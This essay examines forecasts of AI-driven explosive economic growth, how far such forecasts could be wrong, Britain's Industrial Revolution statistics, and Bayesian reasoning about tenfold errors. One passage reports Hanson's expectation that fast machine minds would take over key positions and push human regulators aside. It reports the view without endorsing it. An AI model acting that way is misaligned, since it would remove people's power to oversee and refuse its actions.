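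Most forecasts of explosive growth come from a single feature of standard growth models. An economy can reinvest its output in machines but can't use it to produce more workers quickly, so extra machines eventually have too few people to run them. Davidson found that the models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for labour, because more capital then produces more output, which can be reinvested in more capital. For people who distrust all such models, he added that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that without a deep understanding of why, it would be rash to rule out a further speed-up.

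The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 paper. In Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the criticism is that these results follow trivially from one assumption. If machines do all the work, output can be written as

Y = A × K^α

where K is capital, A is the level of technology and α measures the returns to adding capital. If α is exactly 1, growth stays constant. If it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit, and if it is slightly lower, growth eventually fades.

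That matters more for the distant future than for the next few decades. With a constant share of output invested and α at 0.9, the growth rate of capital falls by about a fifth each time the stock grows tenfold. Starting from 30% a year, capital would still be growing by 24% a year after a tenfold expansion and 19% after a hundredfold one, so the economy would be transformed before growth faded.

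Epoch AI built a more detailed model, called GATE, which simulates investment in AI, the tasks AI automates and the resulting growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of useful tasks, and 30% a year once it had automated about 50% to 70%. They then added three factors that slow growth: investors are unsure how far automation will go, developers can't capture all the benefits of their research, and workers can't change jobs. With all three, growth was 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest East Asian economies in the twentieth century, when AI had automated 40% of tasks. Growth still became explosive near full automation.

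Potlogea and Ho did not take GATE's numbers literally. They considered its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Its estimate of the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion pledged to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, and they could not fully explain the gap. Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said of 30% growth that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

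Most economists' forecasts are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected fourteen, and in twelve of them AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. The lowest is Daron Acemoglu's. He estimated that AI can affect 20% of tasks in the American economy, and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost on average. After allowing for the other costs of production, he found that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the whole decade.

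Goldman Sachs looked at a wider range of work, assumed widespread adoption, and estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make office and knowledge workers 30% more productive and also speed up innovation. More recent estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, are closer to Acemoglu's. Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a very different result by assuming that AI automates every task within twenty years.

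| Forecast | Method | Growth a year ("+" means points added to existing growth) | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson in IEEE Spectrum | Repeats the speed-ups of past eras | 1,500% or more | 32% or more, with the doubling time stretched tenfold |
| Forethought | Time for factories and robots to reproduce themselves | About 100%, for robots | 7%, with the doubling time stretched tenfold |
| Davidson | Growth models in which machines replace labour | More than 30% | About 3% |
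| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth models in which AI workers multiply like capital | More than 30% | About 3% |
| GATE, default settings | Simulation of AI investment and automation | More than 30% with 50–70% of tasks automated | About 3% |
| GATE with three brakes | The same simulation | 12% with 40% of tasks automated | 1.2% |
| Korinek and Suh | AI automates every task within 20 years | 18% | 1.8% |
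| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | Productivity of knowledge workers, plus faster innovation | +2.8 | +0.28 |
| Goldman Sachs | Share of work that AI could take over | +1.5 | +0.15 |
| OECD, 2025 | Savings per task, exposure and adoption | +0.4 to 1.3 | +0.04 to 0.13 |
| Penn Wharton | Exposed share of the economy and cost savings | +0.15 | +0.015 |
| Acemoglu | Share of tasks worth automating | +0.07 | +0.007 |

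Only Hanson's forecast stays above 30% when divided by ten. Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, use 30% as the threshold for explosive growth, so an outcome well above it would have some room for error. Korinek and Suh's 18% is ten times the growth rate they started from, so a tenfold error would bring it back to that rate.

Forecasters disagree by much more than a factor of ten. GATE's forecast of 30% growth implies that AI adds about 27 points, almost 400 times Acemoglu's figure. A tenfold correction to either figure would still leave forecasters disagreeing about whether AI matters much to growth.

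### What AI has added to growth so far

The American national accounts don't list AI separately, so economists have to estimate its contribution from related spending. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, and adjusted for imports, since buying a chip made in Taiwan does not add to American output. They estimated that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imported computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

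Estimates of AI's contribution to growth depend heavily on how imports are treated. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth*, found that the broadest category of technology investment accounted for 50% of American growth over the year to the second quarter. A narrower category accounted for 44%, which fell to 36% after subtracting imports. He settled on about a third.

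The American economy grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) estimates that the boost from computer and software investment and the drag from imported computers and chips nearly cancelled out. That estimate leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, where more of the money stays in the country.

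All these figures measure spending on building AI. The growth forecasts are mainly about what happens when AI does the work, and there is little evidence of that effect yet. Carollo, Crane and colleagues concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on overall productivity was small so far, and that the recent improvement probably came from causes that predate generative AI. Mutikani reported in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The clearest sign of an effect is in the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

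According to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimated that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. A tenth of that growth rate would still be 260% a year. But the sector makes up less than 1% of American output, and the quality adjustment counts a more capable model as more output even if customers pay the same for it.

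Hanson had written that a new era might begin as a small sector growing much faster than the old economy around it, and that overall growth would hardly change until the sector became large. He also warned that many sectors grow this fast for a while, and that nearly all of them slow down as they are limited by the size of the surrounding economy. The AI sector's growth rate is consistent with both the start of a new era and a temporary burst of growth.

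### Caplan's ceiling

Hanson developed his forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world in which emulated human brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan liked the book but rejected its growth rates. On Econlib, Caplan wrote that whatever happens with AI, the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks.

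Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the dangers of AI, replied in the comments by asking what Caplan knew about molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) that Eric Drexler, its best-known theorist, did not. He also asked which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year no matter how far technology advanced. Because Caplan had said "never", his claim required a bottleneck that no technology could remove.

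Forethought used living things to estimate how fast self-copying machines might eventually multiply. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains and complicated bodies. Nothing in physics rules out annual doubling, at least until land or energy runs out.

But Caplan had also named political bottlenecks, which Yudkowsky's question does not address. Even a factory that a machine could build in a week would still require permission. In a longer exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan gave zoning as an example and pointed out that even the most business-friendly places have plenty of regulation.

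Hanson answered that people could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry, since obstacles had delayed both until people overcame them. He also thought a city or nation might clear the obstacles for the chance to dominate the world. Caplan replied that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, so people would have to overcome each obstacle within weeks.

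Caplan allowed a 1% chance that ems would exist within a century. If they did, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that the economy would start doubling monthly. That seems too confident, since Hanson could point to two earlier speed-ups of roughly the same proportion. Caplan's stronger point is that monthly doubling, unlike either earlier speed-up, would leave people no time to pass laws, train workers or settle disputes. Farming populations took centuries to double, and even the industrial economy takes many years.

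Hanson in effect replies that people would no longer be making those decisions. In IEEE Spectrum he expected fast machine minds to take over key positions and push slow human committees and regulators aside. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people would keep the power to say no, which a more accurate estimate of how fast factories can reproduce would not settle.

No margin can answer Caplan's objection, because a margin protects a forecast only against an estimate that is too high. Caplan claims that growth has a ceiling. If g is the growth rate that Hanson's reasoning gives and C is the fastest growth that the bottlenecks allow, actual growth is whichever is smaller:

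actual growth = min(g, C)

Suppose C is 10% a year. Then actual growth is 10% whether g is 150%, 1,500% or 15,000%. Raising the estimate increases the margin but doesn't change the outcome. To defend the forecast, Hanson has to show that C is high, which he tries to do with his arguments about past eras and incentives.

Caplan's ceiling is higher than his tone suggests. Taken literally, his claim that the economy will never double in a year allows growth of 90% a year, three times the threshold for explosive growth. It also allows a tenfold slower version of Hanson's forecast, in which the economy doubles every 30 months instead of every three and grows by 32% a year. Caplan's reasons would apply to 30% growth as well, but he did not say at what rate they would begin to matter.

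The historical record is little help in working out how fast growth could get. The fastest East Asian economies peaked at around 12% a year, while catching up with richer countries. In the Asterisk debate, Clancy pointed out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers had each transformed material life without explosive growth. One of the debaters noted that people do not usually credit past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence, but still took them as a reason to think there was some chance of another. Economists have also tried to calculate the limit by modelling bottlenecks. Potlogea and Ho found that the bottlenecks they added to GATE slowed growth without stopping the explosion. But they conceded that no single model could include every bottleneck, and that each one added to make the results less extreme made it harder to tell whether those results came from the model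 or the modeller.

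## Societies can change greatly while growth figures barely move

Kurzweil accepts a delay, and Hanson's defence works only if the forecast is so high that a tenth of it is still enormous. Others don't defend the growth forecast. They say society could become unrecognisable even if growth is a tenth of what was predicted, because growth figures measure little besides economic output.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. It does not record who does the work, where they live, how long they work or who gets the money. If machines replaced half of a country's workers and output stayed the same, growth that year would be zero, although life would have changed greatly for half the workforce.

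A forecaster using this defence rejects the argument's second premise, that the conclusion depends on growth reaching a threshold. If the conclusion is about how people live and work, a mistake about growth doesn't undermine it, provided the forecaster has other grounds for it. Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best historical test. Economic historians discovered that the accepted estimates of its growth were much too high, then argued for decades about how much of a revolution it had been.

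### How far Britain's growth figures fell

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published growth estimates for the whole British economy from the late seventeenth century onwards. They found a clear break around 1785, after which output per head rose more than three times as fast as it had earlier in the century. Total output was soon growing at about 3% a year and industrial output at about 4%, both unprecedented rates.

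They had very little data. Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, explains that farms and services made up nearly three-quarters of their eighteenth-century index, and that they estimated the output of both from population. They estimated much of manufacturing from trade figures. Growth in the index therefore sped up whenever growth in population or trade did. The index also conflicted with their own study of individual industries. Between 1770 and 1800, textile output rose by only a third in that study, while their manufacturing index more than doubled. For the early nineteenth century, they adjusted money incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index, according to Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*.

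Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley produced much lower growth figures in the 1980s and early 1990s, and corrected an older index of industrial output by Walther Hoffmann. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, explain that Hoffmann had data for only 56% of industry and in effect assumed that the rest had grown equally fast. This doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which had grown much faster than everything else. Broadberry and van Leeuwen built their own yearly series from records of harvests, livestock, factory goods and services.

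| Period | Total output, Crafts and Harley | Total output, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Output per head, Crafts in 1985 | Output per head, Broadberry and van Leeuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69% a year | 0.63% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64% | 0.81% | 0.01% | 0.19% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38% | 1.54% | 0.35% | 0.56% |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90% | 1.69% | 0.52% | 0.25% |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.40% | – | 1.22% |

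The error was larger for output per head than for total output. Total output in the early nineteenth century grew at under 2% a year, not the 3% estimated earlier. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, calculated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 on Deane and Cole's figures and by 29% on Crafts's.

The largest correction was to total factor productivity, the part of growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of extra labour and machines. Economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress. Charles Feinstein, working from Deane and Cole's estimates, had put its growth at 1.3% a year for 1801 to 1830. Crafts now puts it at 0.19%, about a seventh as high. Because it is a remainder, a small mistake in the total can change it by a large proportion. Taking one percentage point off a growth rate of 3% cuts it by a third, but taking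 one point off 1.3% cuts it by more than three-quarters.

Later research has mostly confirmed the lower figures, but Crafts, in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, found that output per worker in industry had grown faster than he and others believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Steam power, the technology most associated with the period, had almost no effect on overall growth at first. Crafts estimated that it added at most 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, or about 1% over seventy years.

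### Whether there had been a revolution

Many historians concluded that there had been no revolution. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) found that most historians now saw only a long, gradual movement of workers out of farming. Social historians had followed the economists and begun to play down changes in class and politics too. The LessWrong essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* concludes that the gradualists have won the debate. However, Crafts himself calls the Industrial Revolution a landmark in economic history in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), though he still describes a gradual acceleration instead of a sudden take-off. Technical progress was dramatic but affected only a small part of the economy.

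Berg and Hudson thought the new figures unreliable. The estimates of how many people worked in each sector came largely from burial records, which contain little information about women and children, and their author had warned of errors of up to 60% even for large groups. The industrial figures left out food processing, distilling, chemicals and engineering. This objection has weakened somewhat since 1990, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen used many new sources and still found slow growth.

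Berg and Hudson also argued that even perfect national accounts could show slow growth during a social revolution, because the accounts do not cover what changed. They drew their evidence from several areas of life.

British woollen output grew by 150% over the eighteenth century, or less than 1% a year, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from about 20% to about 60%. Yorkshire's output therefore grew to about seven and a half times its original size, while output in the rest of the country rose by only about a quarter. To grow that much, Yorkshire's manufacturers had to reorganise credit, trade and production.

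**Women's and children's labour.** Employers tried out factory discipline and new machines on women and children first. The early spinning jenny had a horizontal wheel that best suited the posture of a child aged nine to twelve. *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution* (Humphries, 2012) supports the claim about children, finding an upsurge of child labour in working men's autobiographies, in traditional trades as well as mechanised factories. Historians still disagree about the cause. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) describes a school of thought that attributes the rise to a shortage of adult workers, whereas Berg and Hudson stressed that children were cheap and easy to discipline. In statistics from the period cited by the historian Burnette, women made up 49% of textile workers and 30% of everyone with a recorded occupation.

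**Work and class.** By 1850 far more people worked for wages, in larger workplaces, under managers who planned their day. Protest reached an unprecedented scale. Robert Owen, a factory owner and reformer, wrote in 1820 that the country's productive power had grown enormously while workers could no longer afford comforts they once had. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, likewise found that output per worker grew faster than the buying power of wages.

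Wrigley notes that about 70% of all urban growth in Europe in the second half of the eighteenth century took place in England, which had 8% of Europe's people. Broadberry and van Leeuwen's growth rates imply that Britain's population roughly doubled between 1760 and 1830. Output per head grew so slowly partly because most of the extra output went to feeding, clothing and housing the extra people. Earlier societies had rarely supported such population growth without becoming poorer, and Thomas Malthus argued during this period that population tends to outrun food.

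Wrigley instead concluded from the revision that much of the transformation had happened earlier. Estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century had not changed, so slower growth meant a higher starting point, and Britain's economy in 1760 must have been about 60% larger than Deane and Cole supposed. In towns, occupations and incomes, England had been following a path that the Netherlands took a century before. On this reading, correcting the growth figures changes the estimated date of the transformation, but Britain still ended up as the most productive economy in the world.

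The British case supports the view that growth is a poor measure of social effect. One growth figure was wrong by a factor of nearly seven and another by a factor of three, but the evidence about child labour and Yorkshire wool was unaffected, because historians had it independently from parish registers, factory records and memoirs. Forecasters usually have no such independent evidence. If their only reason to expect great social change is a prediction of fast growth, they no longer have that reason when the prediction fails.

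### Growth that changes lives by itself

Fast growth, however, is itself a social change. Barak's Windows on Theory essay uses post-war Japan as its yardstick. Japan's economy grew by roughly 7 to 10% a year from the 1950s until 1973. Harford (2025) writes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that at 7% a year, people who become parents at 30 could expect their children to be about eight times richer than they are.

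| Growth a year | Output after 18 years (1955 to 1973) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% (Britain, per head, 1760–1831) | 1.06 times | 1.11 times |
| 0.7% | 1.13 times | 1.23 times |
| 1% | 1.20 times | 1.35 times |
| 7% | 3.4 times | 7.6 times |
| 10% | 5.6 times | 17.4 times |

Britain's 29% gain in output per head took 71 years. An economy growing at 7% a year increases its total output by the same percentage in under four years. Japan's output per person grew somewhat more slowly than its total output because its population was rising, but this hardly changes the comparison.

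A tenfold error would have wiped out this kind of change. At 0.7 or 1% a year, Japan's economy would have grown by 13 to 20% between 1955 and 1973, instead of reaching three to six times its size. A forecast that AI will make ordinary people several times richer within a generation depends on fast growth, as Japan's change did, so the British case does not show that it would survive such an error. Harford points out that growth this fast would also be new in the richest economies.

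### What forecasters expect from very capable AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked about growth and social effects together. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers to compensate.

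The respondents first forecast the American economy with everything taken into account, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, does years of research in months or days, and can write a book of prize-winning quality. Robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

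| Median forecast | Growth a year, 2045–49 | The same, rapid scenario | Labour-force participation, 2050 | The same, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62%. The economists forecast a fall to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about ten million lost jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023.

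The typical economist in the survey expects that machines able to outperform people at most tasks would add one percentage point to growth. Karger and colleagues note that even the rapid scenario has precedents. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and labor force participation was low before most women took paid jobs. But a 1950s family that lived on one wage while one adult stayed at home is a poor precedent for a family whose wage earner can't find work. Growth figures alone would make the rapid scenario look like a return to the post-war boom.

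Job losses also help to hold growth down. In the slow scenario, the economists expected labour force participation of 59.2% in 2050. A fall to 55% instead would make the labour force about 7% smaller, which would take roughly 0.3 percentage points a year off growth over 24 years unless machines made up for the missing workers.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario, they found about a one in seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people out of work or no longer looking for it. The respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

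### What one extra point of growth would do

An extra point of annual growth matters a great deal to a government in debt, because faster growth raises tax receipts and makes existing debt smaller relative to the economy. Barak reports that an extra 1.2 points a year would make American public finances sustainable without tax rises or spending cuts. An extra 2 points would be unprecedented for the United States. The economists' rapid scenario adds 1 point, nearly enough to make the debt sustainable. If a forecast of 30% growth overstated AI's contribution tenfold, AI would still add 2.7 points, more than twice Barak's figure.

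The gains from faster growth build up slowly. Karger and colleagues calculate that annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050. The effect on public debt also depends on who earns the extra income. Karger and colleagues review research arguing that the tax system favours machines over workers. If growth comes with fewer people earning wages, the government might collect less from each extra dollar of output than it does now.

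### Effects on work so far

Researchers have already looked for changes in work that growth figures would miss. Their results, summarised by Karger and colleagues, conflict. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became widespread. Older workers were largely unaffected, and wages in the exposed jobs rose. This is consistent with companies keeping experienced staff and no longer hiring beginners.

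Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger in companies that had adopted AI, so something else, such as a general fall in demand, may have caused it. Another group found that the mix of occupations in the American economy had hardly changed. The evidence supports the claim that some young workers may be losing out while the totals look normal, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI is the reason.

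Growth figures can also make a technology's effect look larger than it is. American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. Like Carollo and colleagues, Syverson (2026) doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, which coincided with a wave of job changes and new businesses after the pandemic. Someone who judged AI's social effect by the 2023 productivity figures would have credited it with faster growth that probably had other causes.

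### Would a change that large show up in output?

Barak accepts that GDP will miss many of AI's effects, but he still expects that if AI is as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, the change will show up in GDP. Critics have proposed other measures of progress, but he points out that most tend to rise when GDP does, as an expanded version of the human development index did in the United States and Japan.

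Over a long enough period, the British figures support his view. On Broadberry and van Leeuwen's estimates, output per head rose by about 26% in the seventy years to 1830 and then by about 62% in the next forty. The Industrial Revolution appeared in the output figures two generations after Yorkshire's mills began to take over the wool trade. A forecaster who relies on the British case can fairly say that growth lags behind social change, but not that growth will never come.

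Clancy's point that electricity and computers transformed life without explosive growth appears to help the forecaster more. Conversable Economist adds that 150 years of such inventions left America's long-run growth rate unchanged. But that rate, about 2% a year in output per head, multiplies output per head by almost twenty over 150 years. The inventions helped to sustain this growth, which made Americans far richer than they would have been without it.

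### Changed habits and flat productivity

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Dourado asked, "What if AI changes everything except the economy?" He wrote that computers had changed how he worked almost beyond recognition, yet the smartphone era had been the most stagnant period for American productivity in a century.

Dourado went through the economy sector by sector to see where AI could help. The main problem for housing in big cities is the rules about what people may build. Energy projects wait years for permits and lawsuits. Supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years. In medicine, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of how the industry is run. Better software solves none of these problems. AI could transform the media, but the media make up only about 2% of world output. Harford adds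 that, more generally, people spend a smaller share of their money on a sector as it becomes more productive, so doubling farm productivity again would barely raise GDP.

He also recalled watching a surfing clip as a teenager in 1998, over a dial-up connection at about one frame a second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was completely wrong, but he thinks he would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

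Dourado's account therefore supports the claim that life can change while growth does not, but the changes he describes are on the scale of the smartphone. As a child in Portugal he had two television channels. People now had perhaps a million times more to watch, and he doubted that adding even more would matter much to them. A forecaster who predicted a new industrial revolution, saw a tenth of the predicted growth and then defended the forecast by pointing to changed habits would have replaced the original claim with a much weaker one. Productivity growth has also picked up since Dourado wrote, although Syverson's doubts apply to that too.

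### Which other figures would test the claim

Dourado values economic statistics because they stop people from being fooled by their intuitions. If a forecaster says AI will transform society whatever happens to growth, and names no other sign of the transformation, no evidence could count against the forecast.

Evidence could have contradicted Berg and Hudson's claim about Britain. Working men's autobiographies might have shown no rise in child labour, and Yorkshire's share of woollen output might have stayed at 20%. Someone who makes a similar claim about AI can make it testable by saying in advance which figures should move, by how much and by when. Reasonable candidates include labour-force participation, young people's employment in exposed occupations, hours worked, wages' share of national income, and the concentration of wealth. Consumer surplus, the value people get from a product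 beyond what they pay for it, would help capture benefits that GDP leaves out.

Forecasters seldom make firm predictions about these measures. Of the fourteen growth forecasts that Cunningham collected, eight do not discuss labour's share of income, and thirteen do not discuss consumer surplus.

Karger and colleagues' respondents gave specific figures, but these can also be wrong by a factor of ten. The economists among them expected labour force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. If the actual difference were a tenth of that, about 0.4 points, nobody could distinguish it from the effects of an ageing population.

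## The opposing view: an error that large discredits the forecast itself

Kurzweil would correct a wrong starting figure, accept a delay and keep his conclusion. Hanson could keep his conclusion even if his doubling time were ten times longer, and a forecaster who points to Britain's Industrial Revolution can drop the growth figure altogether. All of them treat the error as a fault in one number. Their critics reply that whoever got that number wrong by a factor of ten also chose the other numbers and the reasoning that connects them. If a kitchen scale shows 10 kg for a 1 kg bag of flour, a sensible cook stops trusting it instead of dividing every later reading by ten, unless she can see that the decimal point is in the wrong place.

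### How much trust a tenfold miss should cost

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the loss. Suppose someone thinks a forecasting model is as likely to be sound as unsound, where "sound" means that its account of what drives the change is roughly right. A sound model misses by a factor of ten 10% of the time, and an unsound one does so 50% of the time. The model then misses by a factor of ten. The chance that it is sound becomes

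(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 17%

The answer depends heavily on what the person believed beforehand and on how often sound models miss.

| Chance of soundness before | Tenfold miss if sound | Tenfold miss if unsound | Chance of soundness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 50% | 35% | 50% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Cotra's forecast could produce almost exactly the numbers in the top row. Her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Alexander's 2022 essay about it, *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky, who expected AI much sooner, gave Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. If transformative AI arrives by about then, someone who had trusted both equally should give Cotra's model a 17% chance of being sound. But they would have no reason to expect less change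 than before, because the model would have erred by predicting the change too late.

An error counts as evidence against a model only if somebody has found it. Rothstein suggested that Kurzweil might have underestimated the brain, so Kurzweil was answering a hypothetical question. Discovering a tenfold error would reduce confidence in the model and make it more likely that the model contains other errors, including some large enough to overturn the forecast.

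A less trustworthy model doesn't make its conclusion false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in safety reports on particle colliders. A report can give only the probability of an event if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of dramatic change by some date, and a person who ignored the model would say 20%. At even odds that the model is sound, the person should say 55%. After the tenfold miss, the figure falls to about 32%. It can never fall below 20% through distrust of the model alone, because 20% is what the person believes without it.

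Ord and colleagues also warn that cautious inputs are not enough, which is a direct objection to the use of margins. A margin of 25 protects a conclusion against a wrong value in the model, but not if the model itself is wrong.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

How often a sound model is off by a factor of ten depends on how its maker built it. Suppose someone makes a Fermi estimate of the number of hairdressers in a city of a million people. They guess that each person has six haircuts a year, a haircut takes half an hour, and a hairdresser works 1,600 hours a year, 60% of them cutting hair. This gives about 3,100 hairdressers. They don't trust any of the five numbers, including the population, to better than a factor of two.

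If all five errors pushed the answer the same way, it would be wrong by 2⁵, or 32 times. Independent errors partly cancel, because some push it up and others down. Each is a step of one doubling in a random direction, and the typical distance covered after n such steps is √n. For five factors the typical total error is

2^√5 = 2^2.24 ≈ 4.7

The true number of hairdressers is then probably between 660 and 15,000. If the errors follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, an estimate like this is wrong by a factor of ten or more about 14% of the time, close to the 10% in the Bayesian example. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three, the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 12, and misses of tenfold or more occur about 35% of the time. A tenfold miss is therefore strong evidence against a forecaster who claimed fairly good inputs, but weak evidence against one who admitted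 the inputs were very rough.

Errors stop cancelling when they share a cause. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 among the five errors raises the typical total from 4.7 to about 15. Astral Codex Ten found this pattern in Cotra's forecast, where one growth rate was much too low and the smaller errors pointed the same way. Caution may have been part of the cause. Karnofsky wrote in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he and Cotra both tend to make their estimates more conservative for burden-of-proof reasons.

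Yudkowsky suspected a different cause, jokingly known as Platt's law, which holds that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted it "within thirty years," and Cotra's 2020 report put it at about 2050. If forecasters adjust their inputs until the date sounds reasonable, their errors are bound to combine to give such a date. Karnofsky replied that his own middle estimate was forty years, and that some people who used Cotra's report got fifteen or less.

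Leaving out a factor is worse than misestimating it, because nothing limits the error. A forecaster who omits a factor in effect sets it to 1, and if its true value is a thousand, the answer is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Among other things, he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper figure. His range allowed for a twofold error, and trying other values for the inputs he knew about would not have revealed the missing one.

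Experts can make this mistake even when they know the physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Flaws in reasoning also accumulate instead of cancelling out. Ord and colleagues counted about thirty steps in one argument for the safety of a collider. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%. The steps in AI forecasts are much shakier. If five steps each have a 10% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 41% chance that at least one is.

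### Yudkowsky's case against dating AI from biology

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, accused a family of forecasts of leaving out factors. The essay is an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted that around 2010 supercomputers would match that speed and human-level AI would arrive. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

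In the dialogue, Moravec defends himself as Kurzweil did. Even two tenfold errors in the same direction, he says, would move the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky answers that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can chart;
- how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to measure;
- how much computing power an AI would need at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

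Not knowing any one of these spoils the prediction. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were known to be true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing the IQ needed today.

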